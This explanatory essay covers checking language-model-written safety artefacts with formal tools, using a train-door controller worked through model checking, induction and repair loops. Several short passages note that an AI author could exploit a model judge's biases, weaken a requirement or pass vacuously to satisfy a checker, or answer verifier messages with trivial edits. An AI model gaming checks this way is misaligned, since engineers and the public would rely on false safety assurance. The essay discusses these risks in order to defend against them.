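# Using formal proof checkers to verify the outputs of large language models in safety engineering

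## Safety documents, proof checkers and language models

Safety engineers work out how a machine could hurt people and show, before anyone depends on it, that such harm is acceptably unlikely. Much of what they produce is text, including lists of dangers, requirements, design descriptions and arguments for a certifying body. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write this kind of text in minutes, and safety teams have started to use them for it. Proof checkers, a much older kind of program, use fixed rules of logic to test whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, or whether a design can ever break a stated rule. Researchers and companies now combine the two by having a language model write a design model, a program or a proof, which a checker then accepts or rejects.

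### From hazard to assurance case

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) uses the running example of a company that builds humanoid robots to care for elderly people at home. The same robot can illustrate one safety job from start to finish.

The job begins with a hazard, which Thomas (2013) defines as a system state that, together with worst-case conditions in the surroundings, will lead to a loss such as a death or an injury. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the same definition in its guide to STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that looks for unsafe commands in a system's control loops. "The arm moves while a person is within its reach" is a hazard because a frail person standing in the wrong place will get hurt, even though often nobody does. Safety engineers draw up the list of hazards, and specialists who know the machine and its users review it.

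From each hazard the team derives at least one safety requirement, a statement of what the system must do, or must never do, to prevent the hazard or the harm it could cause. A requirement for the robot might be "the arm shall stop within 0.2 seconds of a person coming within one metre". Systems engineers review it with the safety team. In the design, engineers decide which sensor detects the person, which controller commands the stop and what happens if the sensor fails. Software architects and safety engineers review those choices. Programmers then write code to implement the design, and other programmers review and test it. The final product is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent assessment body examines it before certifying the robot. Any of these products, from the hazard list to the code,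 is called an artefact.

Researchers have tried language models on most of these safety documents. Siddique cites studies of fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures), tables of what happens when each part fails, and HAZOP, a method from the process industries for working out what follows if a flow or pressure departs from its intended value. The bibliography of *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) also lists work on safety requirements for autonomous driving and on finding objections to assurance cases. The results are uneven. Siddique reports that Diemert and Weber found something useful in 64% of a model's hazard analysis responses, while Qi and colleagues, who tested four leading models on HAZOP, judged only 19% to 37% of the scenarios valid. Newer models would probably score higher, but it is hard to say by how much.

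Hazard analysis has no single set of correct answers. Siddique points out that an unexpected arm movement is minor in a supervised factory cell and critical in the home of someone with dementia, and that both ratings are correct. Five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system, and nobody can confirm before deployment that a list of hazards is complete. A mechanical checker therefore has nothing to compare a hazard list against. It can be used only after someone has turned part of the safety analysis into a formal specification, a statement of required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning.

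### What the checkers take in and what they return

*Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) contrasts testing, which tries particular cases, with formal verification, which aims to prove that a system meets its specification under every possible condition. Engineers use several kinds of tool for formal verification, which differ in what the user has to trust.

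A model checker takes a model of the system, made up of states and the steps between them, and a property such as "the robot arm never moves while the person sensor is on". *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) defines model checking as exploring the model's whole state space. If some sequence of steps breaks the property, the tool returns that sequence as a counterexample, which an engineer can replay. Otherwise, it reports that the property holds for the model. A bounded model checker looks only at runs up to a set length, so finding no counterexample doesn't rule out failures in longer runs without a further argument. Both kinds of checker test only the model, which may leave out conditions that affect the real robot, such as friction, worn cables or a covered sensor.

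A deductive verifier checks program text against a contract that the programmer attaches to each function. The contract consists of a precondition, which callers must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees in return. The verifier turns the code and contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. It then reports either success or the place where the proof failed. A failure may mean that the code is wrong or only that the solver needs a hint. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where the goal is to prove that a function splits a decimal string correctly at the decimal point. The solver has trouble with this proof until someone adds an intermediate fact about how the string breaks into its first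 character and the rest. The tool Laurel uses a language model to write such hints, called assertions, and it generated over half of the ones its test programs needed. Wrong hints are harmless here because Dafny must prove an assertion before using it.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, takes definitions, a statement and a proof, all written as code. Instead of writing out every logical step, users usually call tactics, which are small programs that search for the steps. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, then accepts or rejects the resulting proof. If the kernel accepts it, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. If the proof is incomplete or wrong, the user gets an error and usually a list of the goals still unproved. The kernel is based on the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn's proposal that a program short enough to check by hand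 should be able to check every proof. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), the kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is 430 lines long. Tactics can be complicated and even buggy, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof they produce.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes an agent running Claude that worked with little human guidance. The agent translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for any input under about a gigabyte. Because Lean checks the proof, readers can believe the theorem without trusting Claude.

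Users of Dafny and similar tools have to trust more software than users of tools whose proofs a small kernel can recheck. They rely on the translation into formulas and on a large solver. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, excludes these tools because they do not produce a proof object that such a kernel can recheck. De Moura adds that solver-based proofs often break when the solver changes version or when someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning.

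### A checker's verdict and a model's opinion

Asking a language model whether an artefact meets its requirement would be simpler than checking it formally, but the answers can be unreliable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 26% of the correct programs in one benchmark and 36% in another. When it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix, it rejected 73% and 88%. The models mostly accepted buggy programs less often than they rejected correct ones, but Mistral Small 3.1 accepted 40% of the buggy programs in a set of classic algorithms. Nearly half of the reasons the language models gave for rejecting correct code alleged a flaw in the logic, often without an input that would expose it, whereas a model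 checker that rejects a design has to produce the failing run.

These are old models, and better judges exist. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) compared eight models as judges of proofs about programs written in Rust, and GPT-5.2 accepted none of the incorrect proofs. An engineer who uses GPT-4o's error rates to argue for proof checkers will have to keep revising the argument as models improve.

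*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a stronger reason to use a proof checker instead of a model-based judge. Researchers score model-based judges on average performance, and a good average can hide a systematic failure. These judges are known to favour answers because of their position, their length or because the same model wrote them, and an author under pressure to pass could learn to exploit these biases. The chance of passing a false claim should have a limit that holds for every strategy the author might try, which zero errors on a test set cannot establish. A correct kernel provides that limit because it applies the same rules to every step whatever the author's strategy, and anyone can recheck the proof with a second, independently written kernel.

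### The case for an unreliable author

The argument for putting language models and checkers together has a simple form:

1. Language models write fluent specifications, programs and proofs at low cost, and some of what they write is wrong.
2. A checker rejects every invalid proof, whoever wrote it.
3. The statement that the proof establishes is the one the engineers wanted.
4. So engineers can safely use an unreliable author. Its bad attempts waste computing time and do no other harm.

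*Prediction*, an essay by the computer scientist Kleppmann (December 2025), states this view most clearly. He argues that few engineers use formal verification, even for aircraft and medical devices, because proofs take so much expert labour that, for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. He adds that language models are becoming good at writing proofs, and that their tendency to make things up hardly matters here because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handcrafted code without one. He expects engineers to stop reading the AI-written code, much as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

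His forecast about cost has held up well. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described Claude's proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Kleppmann's description of the checker as itself verified needs a small correction. It is true of HOL Light, which has a certified kernel, but *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) notes that nobody had managed the equivalent for dependent type theory, the kind of logic on which Lean and Rocq are based. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved parts of Lean's kernel correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false statement through. Lean's reference manual also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and sets out stricter checks for them. Kleppmann's argument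 still holds, but "rejects every invalid proof" describes a well-run checking procedure better than it describes a green tick in an editor.

The remaining premise is that the property proved is the property wanted, and most of the later evidence bears on it. Kleppmann raises the problem, asking how anyone knows that "the properties that were proved are actually the properties that you cared about". He answers that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof, and that the risk of losing meaning between prose and formal language is probably manageable. He offers no data for this, and little existed in 2025. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions because proofs have become easier to produce.

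The zlib theorem shows that even a good specification can leave this gap, because two functions that copied their input without compressing it would also satisfy the theorem. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing test suite, which is what ties it to the real library. The gap is wider for a safety requirement, because the formal statement represents a sentence of prose, which itself represents somebody's judgement about frail people and moving arms. A checker establishes conformance (the artefact satisfies the formal specification), but someone else has to establish fidelity (the specification means what the requirement means).

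### What researchers had tried by April 2026

Newcomb and Ochoa's systematic review covers attempts to build formal models of software, or similar diagrams, with language models. They screened 1,193 records from four publishers' libraries and Google Scholar and kept 34 peer-reviewed papers, the earliest from 2022. By their count, 16 papers report strong or promising results, five report weak ones, and the rest fall in between.

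The recurring finding is that language models usually get the syntax of a formal notation right but often fail to describe the intended system. There are exceptions on both counts. In one study, GPT-4 never produced a model in Rebeca, a language for concurrent systems, that compiled at the first attempt. Twelve of the papers use some kind of repair loop to fix errors. In PAT-Agent, for instance, many first drafts compiled but broke some of the requirements, and the language model then used the model checker's counterexamples to revise them until the requirements held. Such loops help, but they accept any edit that makes the property pass, which could include one that makes the formal model less like the system it represents.

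Model checking has received little attention. In seven papers, language models write models for a model checker, and seven more papers cover related tasks, such as repairing specifications, proposing properties or explaining counterexamples. In the one closest to safety engineering, Gonschorek and colleagues compare design models in the engineering tool Simulink with their written specifications before safety analysis. They report success at matching components and connections, which is much easier than matching behaviour.

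The count of 16 successes deserves little weight. Most of the papers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the newest models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, appear in one paper each. Newcomb and Ochoa expect that some weak results would improve on a rerun. The test cases are mostly small and hand-picked. In one of the 16, GPT-3.5 drew diagrams from short descriptions of what a user wants and added elements that the descriptions did not contain. A more serious problem for testing Kleppmann's open premise is that four of the 34 papers mainly checked whether the output compiled or parsed and largely ignored its meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa warn that this practice can give developers "false confidence". One of those four, a test of GPT-5 by Ramani and colleagues, is among the 16 successes.

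## Checking a train-door controller step by step

A controller for one train and one door is small enough to check by hand, but it can still contain a fault that is easy to overlook. This example was made up for illustration. No railway uses the controller, and no language model wrote it.

The state records whether the train is stopped or moving and whether the door is closed or open, so there are four possible states. Both values update together at each step, using a notation that the tutorial for the model checker NuSMV calls parallel assignment. At the start, the train is stopped and the door is closed. The requirement is "always, if moving then closed". A real project would first have to settle whether "closed" includes "locked" and what should happen in an evacuation, but this example uses the requirement as written.

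Safety engineers run such checks on real control algorithms. *Formal Verification of STPA with Model Checking* (2023) describes two case studies that used the model checkers NuSMV and UPPAAL to look for dangerous scenarios during an STPA.

### Three versions of the controller

Suppose that a language model drafts version A with two rules. A closed door may open only if the train is stopped now, and the train may start at any time. A moving train may also stop at any step, and an open door may close. In NuSMV's language the draft looks like this:

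```
MODULE main
VAR
  train : {stopped, moving};
  door  : {closed, open};
ASSIGN
  init(train) := stopped;
  init(door)  := closed;
  next(train) := {stopped, moving};
  next(door)  := case
    door = closed & train = moving : closed;
    TRUE : {closed, open};
  esac;
LTLSPEC G (train = moving -> door = closed)
```

The word `next` introduces the value after the step. Where several values are in curly brackets, the checker considers each of them. It reads the lines between `case` and `esac` from the top and uses the first one whose condition is true. The last line is the requirement, written in temporal logic, a notation for describing how a system behaves over time. `G` means "always".

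Each rule looks reasonable on its own. The model checker begins at the starting state, works out every state that one step can produce and tests the requirement in each. It then does the same from every new state. With version A, it finds a violation in the first round. The door may open because the train is stopped, and the train may start at any time, so both can happen in the same step. The counterexample goes from "stopped, closed" to "moving, open". On a platform, this would happen if the driver pulled away just as a passenger pressed the door button. The door's rule depends only on the train's state before the step, when opening was still safe.

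Version A also has a fault that takes two steps. The door can open while the train waits, and the train can then leave with the door open. A checker that searches outward from the start reports the other fault first because its run is shorter.

Suppose the language model is given the counterexample, in which a train moves with its door open, and produces version B by adding the rule "start only if the door is closed now". This removes the two-step path, because a train with an open door can no longer start. The race remains, because the door is closed and the train is stopped at the start, so both conditions are true and the door can still open in the same step as the train starts. The checker returns the same one-step run as before. A human reviewer could easily have approved version B, since it fixes the more obvious of the two faults.

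Version C also prevents the train from starting in the same step as the door opens. In NuSMV, the train's rule must then refer to `next(door)`, the door's new value. The door's rule cannot also depend on the train's new value, because NuSMV rejects circular assignments. The table lists every step that each version allows.

| State now | Requirement | Next states in A | Next states in B | Next states in C |
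|---|---|---|---|---|
| stopped, closed | holds | all four | all four | all except moving, open |
| stopped, open | holds | all four | stopped, closed; stopped, open | stopped, closed; stopped, open |
| moving, closed | holds | stopped, closed; moving, closed | stopped, closed; moving, closed | stopped, closed; moving, closed |
| moving, open | broken | all four | all four | all four |

From the start state, version C can reach "stopped, open" and "moving, closed", and neither leads to a new state. The search therefore ends after visiting three of the four states, and the requirement holds in all three. The result covers runs of any length, since a longer run can only revisit the same three states. The rules define what would happen next in "moving, open", but no run from the start reaches that state.

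### The same result by induction

A user of a proof assistant would prove version C correct by induction on steps, without listing the states. The user shows that the requirement holds at the start and that if it holds before any step, it also holds after that step. It therefore holds after any number of steps.

At the start the train is stopped, so a requirement about moving trains holds. For the second part, assume that the requirement holds now and let the controller take any step that version C allows. If the train is stopped after the step, there is nothing to prove. If it is moving after the step, there are two cases:

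- **Already moving.** The requirement holds now, so the door is closed now. A closed door may open only if the train is stopped now, and this train is moving. The door stays closed.
- **Now starting.** The train may start only if the door is closed now, and it may not start in a step in which the door opens. The door was closed and stays closed.

The kernel accepts this proof only if the cases cover every possible step. With version B, the user would get stuck on the case "now starting". The door is closed now and must be closed after the step, but no rule in version B prevents it from opening in between. The proof assistant would show that gap as an unproved goal. This goal describes the same race as the model checker's counterexample, but the user has to work out the accident from it.

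Induction is not worth the effort for four states, but it becomes useful as the system grows. If a train has eight carriages with four doors each, and each door can be open or closed, the model has 2³³ states, about 8.6 billion. Each additional door doubles the number. Clarke's *Model Checking* looks back on 27 years of work against this "state explosion". One of the main remedies is to store a large set of states as a single formula instead of a list, which would probably handle 32 identical doors but may not help with a less regular system.

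The inductive proof hardly changes. The requirement becomes "if moving, every door is closed", the starting rule refers to all the doors, and the user picks an arbitrary door and goes through the same two cases. The proof is the same length for 32 doors as for any other number. It also still works if the model replaces "stopped or moving" with an exact speed, which has infinitely many possible values, because the proof depends only on whether the speed is zero. A model checker would need a finite abstraction of the speed. Clarke limits model checking to finite-state systems, although *Model Checking*, a separate survey by Clarke and Lerda, describes extensions to some properties of unbounded systems. The drawback of induction is that somebody has to find the proof, whereas exhaustive search needs only time and memory.

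### The repair loop

Repair loops such as PAT-Agent's automate the revision of version A into version C. If the checker rejects a draft, a program puts the draft and the checker's output into a new prompt, and the language model writes a revision. The loop ends when the checker accepts a draft or after a set number of rounds.

Systems run the repair loop differently. *ModelWisdom* (2026), a toolkit for models in the specification language TLA+, can either suggest a single fix for the user to review or repeat repairs automatically up to a set limit. In the system Newcomb and Ochoa describe, the language model maintains a program and a NuSMV model side by side, and must update one whenever it corrects the other. *VeruSteer* (2026), which uses Verus, a deductive verifier for Rust programs, picks one type of error per round and passes the first message of that type to a repair agent. If the agent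 produces nothing acceptable, the next round starts from the old program.

Some of the errors that come back concern only syntax, and these have become rarer with better models. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to write NuSMV models of plans written in prose, and allowed no repairs. About 35% of GPT-4o's attempts ended in parsing errors, compared with 7% of GPT-5's.

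Once the draft parses, the kind of feedback the model gets strongly affects whether it can repair errors. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested this with 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered, a solver checked each answer against a formal version of the machine's 64 safety requirements, and the model had up to five chances to repair a rejected answer. It repaired 12% of its rejected answers with no feedback, 10% when told only that the answer had been rejected, 59% when also shown which requirements it had violated, and 97% when given a counterexample as well.

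The last jump probably overstates how much counterexamples can help with a design. In this experiment, a counterexample is a state that meets all the requirements but contradicts the language model's answer. If the answer omits the requirement that an alarm must sound, the counterexample shows the alarm sounding, which nearly reveals the correct answer. The counterexample to version A shows an accident, but the language model still has to work out which rule would prevent it.

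If the language model is also allowed to edit the requirement, the easiest way to fix a failed proof is often to weaken the requirement. Even with the requirement locked, a controller that never let the train start would pass, because the requirement applies only when the train is moving.

### How many attempts a loop needs

In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) try to predict how long such a loop will run. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (facts that remain true on every pass through a loop) and getting a solver to complete the proof. In their model, a draft that fails a stage repeats that stage and never returns to an earlier one. Each attempt at any stage succeeds with probability at least δ, whatever happened before.

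Take one stage where the probability is exactly δ, and let m be the average number of attempts it needs. One attempt always happens. With probability 1 − δ it fails, and the process is back where it began, with another m attempts to come on average. So

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m, which gives m = 1/δ.

A higher success probability reduces the average number of attempts. The averages for the four stages add up, so the whole loop needs at most 4/δ attempts on average. If δ is 0.5, that is 8 attempts. If the four stages succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the exact average is about 6.7. The bound is 10 because it uses the lowest probability, 0.4, for every stage.

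Individual runs can take much longer than the average. For setting timeouts, Dantas and colleagues offer a second formula, in which the chance of needing more than k attempts is at most a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. This formula is wrong for four stages in a row. When δ is 0.5, the chance of needing more than 17 attempts is the same as the chance of getting three heads or fewer in 17 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 1 in 157. Under the formula, it would be at most about 1 in 16,000.

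The bound on the average is correct, given its assumptions. Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials confirmed it, but a program ran these trials by drawing random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without using a language model or verifier. The results were therefore almost certain to agree with the theorem. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work and acknowledge that a constant δ is a simplification.

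Real loops do not behave as if δ were constant. In *SkillForge* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote Dafny programs from 178 prose descriptions, with up to five attempts at each:

| Attempt | Programs still unverified | Verified at this attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 127 | 71% |
| 2 | 51 | 21 | 41% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 17 | 2 | 12% |

If every attempt had the 71% chance of the first, fewer than one program would be left after five attempts. Fifteen were.

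Part of this decline is a selection effect, because easy programs pass early and later attempts are mostly on hard ones. Suppose that half of a project's tasks pass a stage with probability 0.9 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.1. An engineer who measures first attempts will find a success rate of 0.5 and expect two attempts per task, but the true average is 5.6. If the program does not meet the requirement, no proof exists, so the success probability δ is zero and the loop never succeeds.

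Attempts also depend on one another, because each revision usually starts from the last draft. A language model that misreads a counterexample once, as with version B, may well misread it again. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that its model, trained on Dafny, often responded to the verifier's messages with trivial edits instead of repairing the proof.

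Studies of ordinary code, where tests or an installer do the checking, show the same flattening:

- Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four repairs per problem. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 22 of 164 problems at first. It fixed 15 of them on the first retry and only one more in the next three. The kind of error mattered too, as the models repaired about 77% of undefined names but only 45% of logical mistakes.
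- Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, allowed ten repairs. Most of the gain came in the first three or four, and there was almost none after the fifth to seventh.
- *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software* (2025) let GPT-5 make up to 30 attempts at installation recipes for scientific software. Success reached 74% by the fifth attempt and levelled off at 83% after about fifteen.

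A four-round limit won't suit every loop, because the number of useful rounds depends on the model and the proof tool. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models write and verify 77 textbook algorithms, with 15 rounds of repair. Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its pass rate in Dafny over those rounds. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving by about the third round, and repairing its old drafts worked no better than using the same amount of computation to generate new ones. Gemini's syntax and type errors mostly disappeared within a few rounds in Dafny but persisted to the end in Verus. No single δ describes all these results, so a project can set a better limit by recording how many of its own tasks pass in each round.

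### When no proof turns up

The counterexample to version B runs from the starting state to an accident, so it proves that the model has a fault. A loop that runs out of rounds without finding a proof is much weaker evidence of a fault. *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (2026), which uses a language model to build formal models, acknowledges that an unproved obligation in its setting does not necessarily mean that the formal model is wrong.

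Adding a lamp to version C shows how this can happen. The lamp is lit when the door is closed and only then. The starting rule now depends on the lamp instead of the door, so the train may start only if the lamp is lit now. (It still may not start in a step in which the door opens.) This controller is as safe as before, because the lamp and the door always agree, but the induction fails. In the case "now starting", the user knows that the lamp is lit and has to show that the door is closed, but the assumption "if moving then closed" doesn't involve the lamp. It doesn't exclude a stopped train with an open door and a lit lamp, so the proof has to cover that state even though no run ever reaches it. From that state, the train could leave with its door open.

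Such a property is true but not inductive. The usual remedy is to prove something stronger, here by adding "if the lamp is lit, the door is closed". The combined statement holds at the start and every step preserves it. Dantas and colleagues describe another remedy, k-induction. The checker searches all runs up to length k and then assumes that the property holds in k consecutive states instead of one. With k equal to 2, the lamp no longer blocks the proof, because it matches the door's state after any step.

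*ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a real run could reach the state in the counterexample. If it could, the property is wrong and the language model should replace it; otherwise, the property needs strengthening. This judgement can be wrong, but Verus still has to accept the repaired proof.

Sometimes the solver returns "unknown" instead of a proof or a counterexample. This happened with a short program that finds the largest number in a list, for which Verus generated a query of 7,083 lines. Yang and colleagues had a language model write a much smaller query about a list of two numbers. The solver quickly found a state that broke the proof, in which both numbers were −1 and the recorded maximum was 0. With this kind of help, their system proved 38% more programs on average than the best earlier tool. Even a good counterexample may not show what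 to repair first. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) points out that one failed proof often has several missing or incorrect invariants behind it.

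## How a valid proof can support a false safety claim

Version C satisfies "always, if moving then closed". A railway's rule book would more likely say "Doors shall not open while the train is moving", which an engineer could translate into temporal logic in two ways:

```
G (train = moving & door = closed -> X door = closed)
G (train = moving -> door = closed)
```

`X` means "after the next step". The first formula means that no door starts to open while the train is moving, and the second means that no door is open while the train is moving.

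Version A satisfies the first formula, because its door rule lets a closed door open only if the train is stopped now. It violates the second, because the door can open in the same step that the train starts. An engineer who picked the first formula would get a valid proof about a controller that lets trains run with open doors.

A controller that opens the door in the same step as the train comes to rest satisfies the second formula but violates the first, so the second is not stricter in every respect. Version C satisfies both formulas.

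### Conformance, fidelity and false assurance

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes the Formal Context Protocol, a method for checking what language models write against the original request. The paper's definitions make the gap in the door example exact. A reading of a requirement is a pair (A, φ), where A is what the reader assumes about the system's surroundings and φ is the property the system must have.

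- An artefact M conforms to the reading if, in every run of M and at every step, φ holds as long as A has held at every step so far. In symbols, M ⊨ (A ⇒ φ).
- A procedure gives false assurance if it certifies the requirement for M although M does not conform to (A\*, φ\*), a faithful reading, that is, one that captures the author's intent.

Suppose the railway meant the second formula. Certifying version A because it satisfies the first formula then gives false assurance. Version C happens to satisfy both formulas, so certifying it against the first doesn't create the same problem. But the wrong formula stays in the project, and a programmer could later change version C back into version A without any proof failing.

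Shashank writes out the intended reading, (A\*, φ\*), only to score experiments. In ordinary work nobody writes it down, and the author may not have decided what it is.

### Eight ways to certify a requirement falsely

Shashank lists eight situations in which a proof of conformance is no evidence that the requirement is met. The door examples in this table are new, and the last column shows what a program can find by itself.

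| Situation | Door example | What a program can find |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | The train in the model can never start, so "if moving then closed" has nothing to test. | A proof that the train never moves |
| Assumptions that exclude the system's own behaviour | The proof assumes that the door never opens, although opening it is the controller's job. | A state that the controller can reach and in which every input breaks the assumption |
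| Infidelity | The formula forbids openings that begin in motion, but the railway wanted no door open in motion. | Only a run on which two readings differ, for a person to judge |
| Conflicting requirements | A second rule says that the emergency handle opens the door at any time, even in motion. | A sequence of inputs on which no controller can obey every rule |
| Undetermined outputs | No rule says that the door must ever open, so a controller that locks passengers in passes. | Two permitted runs with the same history and different outputs |
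| Properties too weak to notice a change | Someone deletes the rule that lets an open door close, and the proof still succeeds although the train can never leave its first stop. | An altered controller that no property rejects |
| Reliance on an unchecked component | The door stays closed in motion only because another firm's door motor ignores the controller's faulty commands. | A violation that appears when the motor may do anything and disappears when it keeps to its contract |
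| A faulty engine or model | A bug makes the model checker pass version B. | A disagreement between two checkers, or between the model and a simulation |

A vacuous proof is a valid proof of a property that holds only because the situation it governs never arises. Conflicting requirements are less obvious, because the proof about version C stays correct when someone adds the rule about the emergency handle. The railway then has to decide which rule takes priority. If it chooses the emergency handle rule, the proof certifies a rule that the railway no longer wants.

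Of the eight, only infidelity always needs a person's judgement, but the mechanical tests for the others vary in strength. For the door model, listing the reachable states settles vacuity completely. Shashank's searches report only real conflicts but can miss some. The test for weak properties makes small edits to the controller, so it may miss what a larger change would reveal. Running a second checker may not expose a bug in the first, because both can have the same bug.

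The test for bad assumptions has a more serious limit. It checks whether an assumption restricts the controller itself, but not whether an assumption about the surroundings is true. Suppose an engineer gets version B past the checker by assuming that the driver and the passenger never act at the same moment. The assumption is false on any busy platform, but it passes the test because the driver and the passenger could always hold back. A language model in Shashank's trials made the same kind of assumption about a neighbouring device, and other checks caught it.

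Proof assistants have the same weakness as model checkers. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function on a suitable non-empty set reaches its largest value somewhere in the set. One version reverses "there is" and "for every", so it says only that for each point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. This is trivially true because x can be y. Another version is false for an empty set. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, and the trivial one is very easy to prove.

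### When the model fits the code but not the train

A simulation can expose errors in a model's description of the program, but it may not help if the model matches the program exactly and is wrong about the train.

Suppose the controller calculates the train's speed from how fast a wheel turns. During braking on a slippery rail, the wheel can turn more slowly than the train travels, or even lock and slide. If it locks, the controller reads zero speed while the train is moving, and version C may open the door. The proof remains valid because it is about the variable `train`, whose value is now `stopped`.

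Real door systems have had similar failures. NBC Bay Area reported that a loose wire on one of San Francisco's Muni trains made the door controller treat a moving vehicle as stopped, so a door opened when a passenger pushed its bar. A proof that assumed the speed signal was true would still have been valid. The door's state is also sensed indirectly. RAIB's *Train door incident on the West Coast Main Line, 19 July 2011* (2011), a bulletin from Britain's rail accident investigators, explains that small switches signal to the train's control circuits whether a door is closed. WMSC (2019), from the safety commission for Washington's Metro, describes a train that set off with its "all doors closed" signal on while red lights outside the cars showed open doors. Several doors were still open at about 33 miles per hour.

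Engineers can model part of this gap by using separate variables for the real speed and the measured speed. If the measured speed may be wrong at any time, the checker will find a run in which the door opens while the train is moving. Engineers can restore the proof by adding a second sensor and assuming that the two are never wrong together. A reviewer can see that assumption and object that two wheels on the same slippery rail may well slide together. This method only works for failures that somebody thought to include.

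The hazard can remain even when a train's doors really are closed. In January 2022 a train in London dragged a passenger trapped in its doors. The investigation report, *Passenger trapped in doors and dragged at Wood Street station*, says that the doors may not detect objects thinner than 30 mm, such as fingers, or soft objects, such as bag straps. The operator warns its drivers that the door interlock shows only that the doors have finished closing, and that it may still be unsafe to leave. The doors met the operator's standards when investigators had them tested. A train can therefore satisfy "if moving then closed" and still drag someone by a bag strap. The formula matches the requirement, but the requirement covers only part of the hazard.

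### Why a program can refute fidelity but not decide it

A program cannot decide whether a formula faithfully translates a sentence, because the sentence's meaning is not a mathematical object that the program can examine. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that an ambiguous sentence may have no single formal meaning. It uses a mechanical test that only approximates human judgments of equivalence.

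Two formulas are much easier to compare. If they differ, a program can often find a run that one accepts and the other rejects. For the two door formulas, this could be the one-step run from "stopped, closed" to "moving, open". At least one of the formulas must then be unfaithful. The railway's staff can tell which without knowing any logic, by deciding whether the door may open if the driver pulls away just as a passenger presses the button.

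The formulas also disagree in the opposite direction on the run from "moving, closed" to "stopped, open", which raises the question of whether the door may open at the moment the train stops. If the railway answers no to both questions, neither formula is faithful alone and the specification needs both.

Shashank compares two readings of a requirement only on behaviour that the other requirements allow, so the author doesn't have to answer pointless questions. For example, if another requirement is that the train must stand still for two seconds before its door opens, the second run breaks that requirement, and only the first question is left.

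### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that it is. The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops, and no program can answer it in every case. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A textbook has a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. It picks polynomial number e and defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k.
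2. It then sets r = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark presupposes that n_e exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, then r is undefined and the remark has no faithful translation.
3. Consider a translator that always answers, either with a faithful translation or with "this statement cannot be translated". It has to work out whether n_e exists for every polynomial on the list.
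4. Polynomials can imitate programs. For any program, there is a polynomial with nine unknowns whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. For that polynomial, n_e exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.
5. No program can decide whether every other program has such an input, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem.

The last step is easier to believe after seeing how the obvious method fails. A search could use the oracle to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, the search will eventually find one, but if the program halts on every input, the search never ends. The proof shows that no method using the oracle works for every program.

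Bastounis and colleagues then add alternating phrases of the form "for every a there is a b" to the definition of n_e. Each extra alternation makes the question harder, and a translator that handles all such definitions would have to answer questions at every level. They conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", by which they mean any problem that a finite number of nested limits can solve.

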